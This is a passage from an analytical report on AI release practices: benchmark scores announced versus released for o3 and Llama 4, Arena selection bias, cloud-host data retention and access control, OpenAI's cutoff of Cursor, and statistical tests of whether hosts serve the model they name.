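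The Indian test could also have warned Microsoft about the chatbot's behaviour before February. *Fortune* describes a complaint about Sydney that a user in India made on 23 November 2022, eleven weeks before the launch. GPT-4 may not have written the replies that prompted the complaint, because Microsoft told Semafor in 2023 that it had been testing a chat feature in India, based on earlier models, since late 2020. Either way, the complaint should have led Microsoft to test for the same behaviour in GPT-4.

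Lokmat Times' *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing* (2023) summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft it might take time to reduce GPT-4's inaccurate and strange responses, and that Microsoft went ahead anyway. If the report is right, OpenAI could advise Microsoft on when to release GPT-4 to the public but either could not or did not stop it. In 2020, by contrast, API customers could not launch without OpenAI's approval.

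### Research on a version nobody else could run

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI's announcement, a team at Microsoft Research published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Bubeck, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2023). They had studied an early version of GPT-4 while OpenAI was still developing it. They concluded that the model could reasonably be viewed as an early and incomplete form of artificial general intelligence, meaning a system with broad abilities to reason, plan and learn at or above the human level.

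Bubeck and colleagues did not know what was in GPT-4's training data, which might have included the questions from any standard benchmark, so they relied largely on tasks of their own. In one, they asked how to make a stable stack of a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. GPT-4 proposed laying the eggs on the book in three rows of three and resting the laptop on top. In another, they asked for a drawing of a unicorn in TikZ, a language for describing diagrams in code. They then deleted the code for the horn and asked the model to put it back, which required it to identify the shapes that made up the head.

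These were sensible ways to test for memorisation, and the results were striking for the time, but outsiders could not repeat the tests on the same model. Bubeck and colleagues requested the unicorn three times over about a month, and the drawings improved as OpenAI refined GPT-4, so even their "early version" changed while they were studying it. They warned that OpenAI had since trained the model further for safety, and that readers might get different results. Readers therefore could not confirm or refute the paper's results by asking the public GPT-4 for a unicorn.

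Readers also had to trust the choice of examples. Bubeck and colleagues acknowledged that their approach was subjective and informal, and they worked for a company that was selling products built on the model. OpenAI had answered complaints about selected GPT-2 examples by publishing unselected samples and later the weights. Neither company did anything comparable for the early GPT-4 or explained how the version in the paper related to the early version in Bing, so readers could not tell whether the model that solved the egg problem was the one that had alarmed Roose.

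Other researchers could at least reuse the tasks on models they had access to. But publishing the tasks put them on the web, where developers collect training data, so a later model that solves the egg-stacking task may have been trained on the answer.

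## o3 and Llama 4, 2024–2025: announced scores and released models

In 2023 Microsoft's researchers described a version of GPT-4 that nobody else could run. OpenAI's o3 and Meta's Llama 4 raised the same problem with test scores, because each company announced a result from a version it did not release. Outsiders who tested the released models on the same benchmarks got much lower scores. These gaps had several possible causes, not all of which reflect badly on the developer.

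### OpenAI's o3

OpenAI presented o3 on a livestream on 20 December 2024. It is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of working before it answers. At first OpenAI gave access only to researchers who wanted to help test its safety, as the independent researcher Simon Willison noted during the broadcast. OpenAI released a model called o3 to customers on 16 April 2025.

Two results stood out in December. OpenAI said o3 had solved 25.2 per cent of the problems in FrontierMath, SiliconANGLE (2024) reported, when the best rival managed about 2 per cent. The research institute Epoch AI built this set of mathematics problems with more than 60 mathematicians, and a typical problem takes a specialist several hours. The second result was on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that most people find easy. Each puzzle shows a few examples of one coloured grid turning into another, and the solver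 must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o had scored 5 per cent.

OpenAI ran the FrontierMath test itself. The nonprofit ARC Prize tested o3 on 100 unpublished ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and described the results in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024).

| Benchmark | Version shown in December 2024 | Model released in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 25.2% | About 10% |
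| ARC-AGI-1, less computing | 75.7% (6 attempts per puzzle) | 41% ("low" setting) |
| ARC-AGI-1, more computing | 87.5% (1,024 attempts per puzzle) | 53% ("medium" setting) |

The April figures come from Epoch and ARC Prize. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that o3 on the medium setting answered 93 of the 100 puzzles, and ARC Prize marked the other seven wrong. Even if o3 had solved all seven, it would have reached only 60 per cent. On the high setting it answered 37 puzzles and got 82 per cent of those right. ARC Prize kept this result off its leaderboard because the answers that came back first tended to be for easier puzzles.

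In *OpenAI's dirty December o3 demo doesn't readily replicate*, the critic Gary Marcus quotes ARC Prize's Mike Knoop as saying that the failed high-setting runs used up a test budget of more than $50,000. Marcus was right that customers could not get the performance OpenAI had shown. But the April results don't mean that the December ARC-AGI-1 scores were false, because ARC Prize had run that test on its own unpublished puzzles, a check that the FrontierMath score lacked.

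### Why the scores differed

OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the April model was a different version from the December one. It could take images as input, which the December version could not, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products. Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said the company had also made it cheaper and faster, according to a TechCrunch report that BusinessGhana reprinted. OpenAI had trained the December version on 75 per cent of ARC-AGI-1's public training puzzles, but said it had not trained the released version directly on the benchmark. Developers are allowed to train on those puzzles, but doing so makes the comparison with GPT-4o less even, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training to see how much it helped.

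The December version also used far more computing per question. By ARC Prize's figures, both December runs used about 56,000 tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads and writes) per attempt, but the larger run made 1,024 attempts instead of 6. It used about 172 times as much computing and scored 12 points higher. Using prices OpenAI published later, ARC Prize estimated that the smaller run cost $26 a puzzle and the larger one $4,560. It had paid people about $5 a puzzle. ARC Prize said every setting of the released o3 used less computing than the version it had tested.

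Extra attempts help only if the system has a way to choose between the answers. Epoch AI later pooled 127 runs of FrontierMath by various models and found that 165 of the 290 problems, or 57 per cent, had been solved in at least one run. Epoch could count these because it had the solutions, but a mathematician who didn't know the answer would have had to work out which run was right.

The harness is another possible cause. Epoch's harness lets a model run Python code before submitting an answer, but limits the number of tokens it can use. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that Epoch raised the limit tenfold in November 2025, to a million tokens, because models were increasingly exceeding it. The limit in April was therefore probably about 100,000, which may have stopped o3 before it finished some problems. Epoch also thought OpenAI might have used a more powerful harness.

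According to *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, OpenAI reported a FrontierMath score of over 32 per cent for the smaller o3-mini with a Python tool, while Epoch measured 11 per cent. Outsiders cannot tell how much of that gap came from the harness and how much from the amount of computing used or the choice of problems.

OpenAI tested o3 on a set of 180 problems, and Epoch tested it on a later set of 290. If the added problems were harder, the same model would score lower on the later set, but this probably doesn't explain the whole gap. A score of 25.2 per cent on 180 problems means about 45 solved. If all 45 were also in the larger set, a model that solved only those would still have scored between 15 and 16 per cent. The gap is also too large to be due to chance.

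The best clue is in OpenAI's own December chart, which included a lower score that matched Epoch's, as BusinessGhana pointed out. Mark Chen of OpenAI also said on the livestream that o3 passed 25 per cent "in aggressive test-time compute settings". This suggests that the amount of computing per question, perhaps together with the harness, mattered more on FrontierMath than the change of version. OpenAI had therefore disclosed the lower figure, although most people remembered the higher one. On ARC-AGI-1, where the benchmark and the tester stayed the same, the likely causes are the version and the amount of computing, but outsiders could not separate their effects without access to the December model.

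### OpenAI's stake in FrontierMath

OpenAI had also paid for FrontierMath, but the public learned this only around the time of the o3 announcement. In January, Fortune (2025) called the affair "a bit of a benchmarking scandal".

In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI said that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. OpenAI had the problems and their solutions, except for a set of 50 for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch was still finalising that set when it wrote this, so the set was no safeguard for the December score. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to show anyone else the questions and answers. OpenAI could therefore test its own models on FrontierMath whenever it liked, unlike its competitors.

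Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to reveal who had funded the work. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 and got permission shortly before the o3 launch. Its contract allowed it to tell the mathematicians that an AI company had sponsored the work, but many of them never heard this. Epoch accepted that it should have been more open with them.

None of this shows that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems, and Epoch staff said OpenAI had promised verbally not to. But even without training on a test, a developer that scores many candidate versions on it and keeps the best one will tend to end up with too high a score. The 50 problems with withheld solutions offer a partial check, since a much lower score on them than on the rest would be suspicious. Epoch's score of 10 per cent can't settle the question, because OpenAI had the solutions to most of those problems too.

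### Llama 4 and the vote-based ranking

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on 5 April 2025, and published the weights of both. In its announcement, Meta reported a score of 1417 for Maverick on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard also known as LMArena and now called Arena. That score put Maverick second, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A visitor to the Arena types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one or declares a tie. A simple count of wins would favour models that faced weak opponents, so the Arena uses a statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each language model a strength and sets the probability that a model with strength *a* beats one with strength *b* at *a* / (*a* + *b*). A model of strength 3 should beat a model of strength 2 in 60 per cent of votes. The Arena finds the strengths that best fit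 all the votes and converts them to a scale on which a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64 per cent of the time. Two models can be compared without meeting directly, as long as a chain of shared opponents connects them.

The votes measure which answer people prefer, so a friendly, well-formatted reply can beat a more accurate one. The version of Maverick that scored 1417 was an "experimental chat version" that Meta had "optimized for conversationality". Meta disclosed this in its launch materials, but The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) describes the disclosure as fine print. Willison, who had been impressed by the ranking, told The Verge: "I can't even use the model that they got a high score on."

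People soon noticed the difference because they could download the released Maverick. The Decoder reported that testers found it performed differently outside the Arena, even with the standing instructions Meta recommended. Two days after the launch, the Arena's operators said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model for human preference. They published more than 2,000 of its head-to-head results and promised to add the released version (statement in Willison, 2025). *Meta's Maverick AI Falls Short in LM Arena Benchmark Rankings* (AI News) reported that the released version ranked below three older models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

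Meta denied a separate rumour that it had trained Llama 4 on test questions, and blamed uneven quality on software that was not yet stable after the launch. Faulty software might explain some disappointing answers in the first days, but Meta had said that the high score came from a different model from the one it released.

### Choosing the best of many variants

Meta had tried many more variants on the Arena than the one it announced. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed about 2 million votes covering 243 models from 42 providers, from January 2024 to April 2025. To find models that developers were testing under false names, they also collected about 5,800 match-ups from the site between January and March 2025. They identified 27 private variants from Meta, all in the month before Llama 4, and 10 from Google. A separate Arena leaderboard for images had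 another 16 from Meta. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this.

To see how much a developer could gain from this, Singh and colleagues secretly entered the same Cohere model twice. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

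The identical copies received different scores because each score was an estimate of the model's strength from a limited number of votes. Each had a margin of about 20 points either way, or a typical error of about 10 points. Suppose Northfield enters several identical copies of Larch, all with a true score of 1060, and reports only the highest result.

| Identical copies entered | Highest score, on average |
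|---|---|
| 1 | 1060 |
| 2 | 1066 |
| 10 | 1075 |
| 27 | 1080 |
| 50 | 1082 |

Every copy is equally good, so the whole increase is due to luck. A single copy has about a 2 per cent chance of scoring at least 20 points too high, and the chance that at least one of 27 copies does is about 46 per cent. Northfield could report the highest score without falsifying anything, simply by leaving out the other 26.

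The Arena replied point by point, saying that the two Cohere scores were consistent with ordinary noise because their margins of error overlapped. This is true, but a developer that reports only its highest score takes advantage of that noise. The two sides agree that choosing the best score inflates it, but disagree about how much. The Arena put the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, half the figure in the table. A typical error of 5 points instead of 10 would account for the difference.

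Singh and colleagues had claimed a larger effect based on a simulation. Their paper is inconsistent about the size, giving a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. The Arena objected that these numbers depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants would differ. The objection is fair, because a gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires them to vary by about 27 points, and the only real evidence of how much variants differ is Cohere's single pair of different versions.

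If the variants do differ in quality, picking the best one brings some real improvement, and the Arena argued that benchmarks are meant to help developers find their best model. But a model can improve at pleasing Arena voters without improving much at anything else. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a small model's training from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate on 500 difficult Arena questions rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, while its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 66.5 to 65.9 per cent. The Arena pointed out that the answers were judged by another language model rather than by people, so the experiment doesn't show how far the model would have risen on the real leaderboard.

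The Arena also said that selection bias disappears as new votes arrive. The bias does shrink, but if the Arena counts old and new votes equally, a model that launches after 2,000 votes still has half of its initial bias after another 2,000. By then the developer has published its launch post and newspapers have reported the ranking. The Arena promised to mark a model's score as provisional until the model had collected 2,000 new votes, but only if its developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel.

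The Arena's operators had said in an earlier response that they publish a score only for the model a company releases. Willison replied that this missed the point, because a company could test dozens of models, release the one with the highest score and keep the rest secret. The rule failed in a more basic way with Llama 4, when the Arena published a score for a version of Maverick that Meta had not released.

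It is harder to judge whether every developer had the same opportunity. The Arena said its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that anyone could enter as many variants as the Arena could handle. Singh and colleagues said they learned about multiple private tests only after asking the operators about something else, and found none from academic laboratories. Both accounts could be true if private testing was open to all but few people understood that. The Arena agreed to state explicitly in a future policy that all developers may test several variants.

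### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the late model card

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro, which ranked just above Maverick in April, available on 25 March 2025. It did not publish the model card, a shorter counterpart to a system card, until 16 April. Google said it waited because the first release was experimental.

Outsiders saw o3's scores before they could use the model, whereas they could use Gemini 2.5 Pro for three weeks before they could read Google's account of its safety tests. During those weeks, users could look for faults themselves, but they could not tell which dangerous abilities Google had tested for or what it had found. The "experimental" label described the product's commercial status and did not reduce the risk to people already using it. Even an accurate model card, if published after release, comes too late for critics to raise objections beforehand.

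### Where the benchmarks stand now

The scores from this period are now only of historical interest. In July 2026 ARC Prize verified a score of 97.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. ARC Prize had introduced a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025, and the released o3 scored under 3 per cent on it. ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 a year later, and scores on it still depend on the harness. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9 per cent in one with memory features that OpenAI had designed.

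Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update to FrontierMath that corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12. The earlier version, which produced both of o3's scores, may therefore have marked some correct answers wrong. In September 2026, Epoch declared Tier 4, the hardest group of problems, saturated after GPT-6 Astra had solved nearly all of it.

Arena scores have no maximum, and they depend on which models are competing and what people ask. Singh and colleagues found that the share of non-English questions rose from 23.9 per cent in April 2023 to 43.5 per cent in January 2025, which would help a multilingual model even if the model itself had not changed.

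### What a checkable claim would state

Suppose Northfield wants outsiders to be able to check Larch's score on a mathematics test. Its launch post could say:

> Larch-0407, the version all customers receive, solved 87 of the 290 problems in the March edition of the test. It made one attempt at each problem in the test's public harness, with a Python tool and up to a million tokens. The average cost was $2 per problem. Our usual safeguards were on. We ran the test ourselves, had access to 240 of the solutions, and had already tried six other versions on the same problems. Their scores are in the appendix.

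This is longer than "Larch scores 30 per cent", but each detail would clear up something left unclear about the o3 or Llama 4 scores. If Meta's headline had given the exact version name, people would have known immediately that they could not download the model that scored 1417. The number of attempts and the cost would let readers distinguish a result that customers can get for $2 from one that costs $4,560. Knowing the harness and the edition of the test, Epoch would not have had to guess why its score differed from OpenAI's.

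The last part of the statement covers Northfield's own advantages. Readers could take into account its access to the solutions, which they could not do with FrontierMath until January 2025. They could also use the six other scores to judge how much of the result was luck. Testing by an outsider would be better still, preferably on problems Northfield has never seen.

Northfield would also have to keep Larch-0407 available after the launch. ARC Prize knew many details of its December test of o3, including the number of attempts and tokens, but could not repeat the test in April because OpenAI was offering a different model.

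## Models sold through other companies' clouds and apps, 2024–2026

The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 differed from the version it had shown in December 2024, but customers of OpenAI's API knew which company was running the model. Many people instead reach a model through a cloud host or another company's product, where two or three companies can change, record or cut off what the customer receives.

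### Who controls what

Amazon Bedrock, a service from Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), offers models from many developers through one API. Microsoft Foundry and Google's Agent Platform do much the same on their own clouds. Cursor is a code editor in which users choose a model from one of several developers and ask it to write or change code.

| | Developer's own app, such as ChatGPT | Cloud service, such as Bedrock | Product, such as Cursor |
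|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer runs the model | The host runs the model on its machines | Cursor sends requests to whoever runs the model |
| Version | The developer chooses | The customer picks from the host's list | Cursor decides which models to list |
| System prompt (standing instructions) | The developer writes it | The customer writes it | Cursor writes it |
| Filters | The developer's | The developer's, plus the host's abuse detection | The developer's, plus any that Cursor adds |
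| Logs | The developer keeps them | The host keeps them, and may pass them to the developer | Cursor and the company running the model can both keep them |
| Price | The developer sets it | The customer pays the host | The customer pays Cursor |
| Customer vetting | The developer | The host, with the developer's approval for restricted models | Cursor |
| Cutting access | The developer can block a user | The host can suspend a customer, and the developer can have the model withdrawn | Cursor can block a user, and the developer can cut off Cursor |

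Companies rarely publish their contracts, which can change any of these entries. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it decided what the model would refuse on Bedrock, while AWS decided which of its ordinary customers got the model first. Anthropic's safeguards sent harmful prompts about subjects such as cybersecurity and biology to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to AWS, customers paid the lower Opus price for those answers. AWS gave customers access to Fable 5 gradually, based on how much they already used Bedrock.

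AWS sold Claude models through both Bedrock and the Claude Platform on AWS, which gives customers Anthropic's own platform through their Amazon account, so "available on AWS" could mean either. Fable 5 launched on Bedrock in only two of Amazon's regions, Northern Virginia and Stockholm, but the Claude Platform on AWS offered it in North and South America, Europe and Asia Pacific.

Either AWS or Anthropic can end a customer's access. Under *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS can ask customers how they are using a model and suspend them if they break the terms or do not reply. Three days after Fable 5's launch, AWS withdrew it from all customers at Anthropic's request, because of a US government order.

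### OpenAI's models move beyond Microsoft's cloud

After Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to GPT-3 in 2020, Azure was for years the only outside cloud that sold OpenAI's closed models. When the two companies renegotiated their partnership in October 2025, they announced that Azure would keep exclusive rights to OpenAI's API until OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence. They made an exception for US national security customers and let OpenAI offer its non-API products on any cloud. Other hosts could already run the gpt-oss models, because OpenAI had published their weights.

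The exclusivity ended sooner than those terms suggested. By autumn 2026, AWS's rules for Bedrock covered OpenAI's closed models as well as gpt-oss. If a classifier flagged a request to one of the closed models, AWS kept the request for up to 30 days, though eligible customers could ask it to keep nothing. AWS had no such retention requirement for the main gpt-oss models.

A second host gives customers more choice, but OpenAI then has another company to coordinate with. If OpenAI finds a fault in a model, both hosts have to apply the fix. If OpenAI bans a customer for misuse, that customer may still have an account with AWS or Microsoft.

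### Fable 5's logs

Some misuse is hard to recognise from a single request. An attacker could split the work of writing a malicious program into twenty harmless-looking tasks and send them from several accounts over a week. To detect this, someone has to keep the requests and compare them.

Anthropic gave this reason for keeping all Fable 5 prompts and answers for 30 days. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds that some attackers use credentials stolen from legitimate businesses, and that Anthropic never trains on business customers' data without permission. The policy covered every platform that offered the model. *Covered Models*, Anthropic's list of models with these extra rules, says the rules "follow the model", including onto other companies' clouds.

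Before Claude Fable 5, prompts and answers for every model on Bedrock stayed inside AWS, and the models' developers never saw them, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). To use Fable 5, customers had to choose a setting called "provider_data_share", which let AWS send their data to Anthropic. The June edition of AWS's *Data retention* listed no other option for the model.

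Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, argued that AWS had given up Bedrock's main advantage, its neutral position between customers and developers. InfoQ also quoted a Reddit user with health data who had the necessary privacy contract with AWS but not with Anthropic. AWS let organisations stop staff from turning on data sharing, but it described this control in a subsection of its documentation and did not notify security teams before the launch. It also logged changes to the setting separately from ordinary Bedrock activity, so a company's existing alerts could miss them.

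Anthropic also told organisations that used Claude without data retention on Google's cloud or Microsoft Foundry to turn retention on before using the new models. Those on Google's cloud had to allow data sharing with Anthropic for each project.

The arrangement on Bedrock had changed by the time Anthropic released Fable 5.1 at the end of August. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 on AWS*, an AWS announcement reposted by HKU SPACE, describes a new setting called "aws_review". AWS now keeps the data, and its own staff carry out any human review.

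| Stage | Who keeps the data from Bedrock | Who may review it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models before Fable 5 | AWS, if anyone | Anthropic does not see it |
| Fable 5 at launch, June 2026 | Anthropic, for up to 30 days | Anthropic |
| Fable 5 and 5.1, autumn 2026 | AWS, for up to 30 days | AWS |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, planned | The customer, in its own cloud account | Automated systems, then the customer's staff |

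A November edition of AWS's *Data retention* says that AWS no longer shares content with any developer, even for customers who still have the old setting. It isn't entirely clear whose prompts Amazon's staff might read, because the same page says AWS may review any request to Fable 5, while the page on abuse detection mentions human review only for flagged requests. Anthropic says it keeps data for at least 30 days, and longer during a safety investigation, while AWS says it keeps data for up to 30 days.

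The change addressed the privacy complaint, but it may have made misuse harder to detect. If an attacker sends ten of the twenty tasks through Bedrock and the other ten through Anthropic's own API, each company can compare only the ten it received. On its pages, AWS rules out sharing the content with Anthropic and does not mention any other way for the two companies to exchange warnings. Anthropic's original rule handled this case better, because Anthropic would have had all twenty.

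Anthropic developed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with more than 100 customers, including large banks. A customer will be able to keep the records in its own cloud storage, under its own encryption keys. Automated systems will search the records for signs of serious misuse and send warnings to the customer. No Anthropic employee will need to read the data. Until Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 with no data retention. AWS says this arrangement will run until the end of 2026.

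Sending the warning to the organisation using the model should work well when someone steals a bank's credentials, since the bank wants to catch the thief. It works less well if the organisation itself is misusing the model. Limiting the scheme to vetted businesses reduces that risk, and Anthropic's real-time filters still apply to everyone. Anthropic also lets some products built on Claude offer no data retention to their own business customers, which adds another company between Anthropic and the user.

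### Who may pass access on

OpenAI and Google have programmes that give cybersecurity firms models with lighter safeguards, but they have different rules about building those models into products or services the firms sell.

In August 2026 OpenAI expanded its Daybreak programme so that firms such as Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks could put its restricted models into security products and use them in client work, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*. In testing, one of those models, GPT-5.6-Cyber, responded to 95 per cent of requests for advanced cybersecurity work, compared with 1.5 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model OpenAI made it from.

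Google does not let members of its Fairwind Program share, redistribute or sell access to its frontier models. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* says that only a member's own cybersecurity, incident response and penetration testing teams may use the restricted Gemini model, and that the member must track each employee's use. Google also checks the background of every organisation that applies.

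Google's rule makes misuse easier to trace, because every user works for an organisation that Google has checked. But a small hospital with no security team has nobody who can use the model, even though Google lists healthcare providers among the groups it wants to protect. Under OpenAI's rule, the hospital could buy a product or service from CrowdStrike.

The risk of OpenAI's approach depends on what the security firm builds. If its product only scans a client's code and suggests repairs, the client has little chance to request an attack. A managed service is safer still if the firm's own staff operate the model. But a product with an open text box could give clients nearly the same abilities as the firm, and OpenAI would then depend on the firm to check those clients. OpenAI could review such products before they go on sale, as it did in 2020 with products built on GPT-3.

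### OpenAI and Cursor

On 14 August 2026, SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Anysphere, the parent company of Cursor, which had used OpenAI's models for nearly four years. SpaceX, which Elon Musk runs, already owned his AI company xAI, so one of OpenAI's distributors now belonged to a competitor.

OpenAI's contract gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. On 28 August it told SpaceX that it intended to cancel, and proposed 12 November as the last day, which gave 76 days' notice, the longest the contract allowed. Existing models would keep working until then, but Cursor would get no new ones, including the forthcoming GPT-6 Astra.

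OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not be confident SpaceX would follow OpenAI's terms of service. It based this on its dealings with Musk's other companies, saying that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. The admission concerned distillation, the training of one model on another model's output. A popular coding tool like Cursor could supply a great deal of such output.

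OpenAI did not accuse Cursor of breaking any rules. Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, said his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. He said OpenAI's models handled only about 5 per cent of Cursor's user traffic. OpenAI had a plausible reason to worry about distillation and an obvious commercial reason not to supply a rival, but outsiders can't tell how much each mattered.

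Cursor users could still have reached OpenAI's models after the cutoff. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* explains that users could enter their own OpenAI API key and pay OpenAI directly, which would work for Cursor's chat and agent features but not for autocomplete, background agents or automatic model selection. They could also install OpenAI's own coding extension. International Business Times passed on a report that they could connect through Azure or Bedrock as well. Through any of these routes, OpenAI's answers would still have appeared in an editor owned by SpaceX. Ending the contract would have reduced the output passing through Cursor without making distillation impossible.

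OpenAI did not enforce the 12 November deadline. It extended Cursor's access that day and announced a new agreement with SpaceX on 2 December, according to *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026). SpaceX had just renamed Cursor as Grok Build. The editor now offered the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra.

OpenAI said the agreement put stronger protections around the use of its models and their output, and that the two companies had made technical progress that made this possible. It did not describe the protections. According to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*, neither company disclosed the financial terms. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI solved the problem it had described in August or decided to accept it. For three months, developers who used Cursor had to plan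 for losing a model because of a dispute between two of their suppliers.

### Whether different hosts serve the same model

A customer who picks a model from a host's list usually trusts that the name is accurate. *KBF* (2026), a paper on testing resellers, lists changes that an intermediary can make without telling anyone. The intermediary can send requests to a different model, add hidden instructions, alter the settings that control how the model chooses words, or quantize the model, which means storing its weights with less precision so that it is cheaper to run.

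Language models choose words partly at random, so comparing one answer from each host reveals little. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) collected many answers to the same prompts from a host and from a reference copy of the model, then tested statistically whether both sets could have come from the same source.

Their test uses a measure called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which starts from a score for how similar two texts are:

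> MMD² = average similarity within the reference answers + average similarity within the host's answers − 2 × average similarity between the two sets

Suppose the prompt is to name a colour, and two answers have a similarity of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Northfield's copy of Larch answers "blue" 60 per cent of the time and "red" 40 per cent, while Brightwater's answers "blue" 90 per cent and "red" 10 per cent. The average similarity is 0.52 within Northfield's answers, 0.82 within Brightwater's and 0.58 between them, so MMD² is 0.52 + 0.82 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.18. It would be zero if the two copies behaved identically. Because real samples vary by chance, the test also estimates how often two samples from the same source would differ by that much.

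Gao and colleagues compared whole passages character by character. With an average of 10 samples per prompt, their test detected a range of deliberate changes to a model, such as quantization, with a median success rate of 77.4 per cent. They also tested 31 commercial endpoints (a host's connection point for a particular model) that served four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven (35 per cent) gave a different distribution of answers from the weights Meta had published.

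Chance alone is unlikely to explain eleven flagged endpoints out of 31, because a test with a 5 per cent false alarm rate would wrongly flag only one or two if all 31 were faithful. But a difference in output does not necessarily mean lower quality, and a customer might not notice it.

*DiFR* (2025) found that hosts still differed a year later. It compared several hosts of the small model Llama 3.1 8B with a local copy, using about 500,000 tokens from each. All the copies chose the most likely token at every step, which removed most of the randomness. The results varied substantially, and Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra were among the hosts that diverged more from the local copy. Heavy quantization could cause the divergence, but so could something harmless, such as a different format for marking where the user's message begins.

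Small models may also be harder to check from ordinary text. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) trained a simple classifier on short sequences of characters from answers published by Gao and colleagues. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the classifier scored 1.00 at recognising a 70-billion-parameter Llama model stored at 4-bit precision, and 0.99 at 8-bit. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the scores were 0.53 and 0.45. The classifier identified which of nine hosts had produced a text with 13 per cent accuracy, against 11 per cent for guessing.

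Hosts can have good reasons to quantize a model, since many customers would accept slightly different answers for a lower price. *Token Arena* (2026), a benchmark for comparing hosts, therefore penalises hosts that sell materially different output under the same name without notice, but not hosts that disclose quantization in the product's name. This standard is reasonable because customers who know about the change can test whether it matters for their work.

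### What the tests cannot cover

The Llama tests depended on open weights, which let researchers run the model themselves as a reference for each host. Nobody outside Anthropic and its hosts can do this with Fable 5. A researcher could compare Bedrock's answers with those from Anthropic's API, but would have to trust that Anthropic's version was the right reference and had not changed during the test. The finding that 11 of 31 endpoints differed therefore does not estimate how often Bedrock or Azure alters a closed model. Those hosts also have contracts with the developer, whereas anyone can download Llama and sell access to it.

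There is some evidence about closed models, but it comes from unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test by Gao and colleagues to three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer models such as GPT-5. At one of them, both GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini gave answers statistically different from OpenAI's on a mathematics test and a science test. This is a good reason to avoid such resellers, but it is weak evidence about a large cloud company with a contract.

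*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) notes that even when a reseller's answers clearly differ from the real model's, a tester who sees only the answers cannot tell whether the reseller substituted another model or changed the setup around the real one, for example by adding a search tool. A dishonest reseller could also recognise the test questions and send only those to the real model.

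Hosts could provide better evidence. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* describes a method called TOPLOC, in which the host records a compact fingerprint of the model's internal calculations as it answers. Someone with the weights can later use the fingerprint to detect a change of model, prompt or precision. Customers of a closed model could not do this because they lack the weights, but the developer could, and its contract with the host could require the fingerprints.

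## Claude Mythos Preview, 2026: a model for selected partners only

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Instead, it gave about 50 organisations access under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix security flaws in widely used software.

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, and Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) attributes its skill at finding software flaws to its general ability to write code and reason. The same skill helps an owner repair a program and a criminal break into it. Anthropic expected other developers to reach this level soon, and wanted the owners of important software to have the model first. OpenAI had also hoped to gain time by holding back GPT-2.

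Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states that the decision to limit Mythos Preview to selected partners did not stem from the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's written policy on catastrophic risks. On Anthropic's reading, then, the policy did not require the restriction and would not necessarily require one for a similar model in future.

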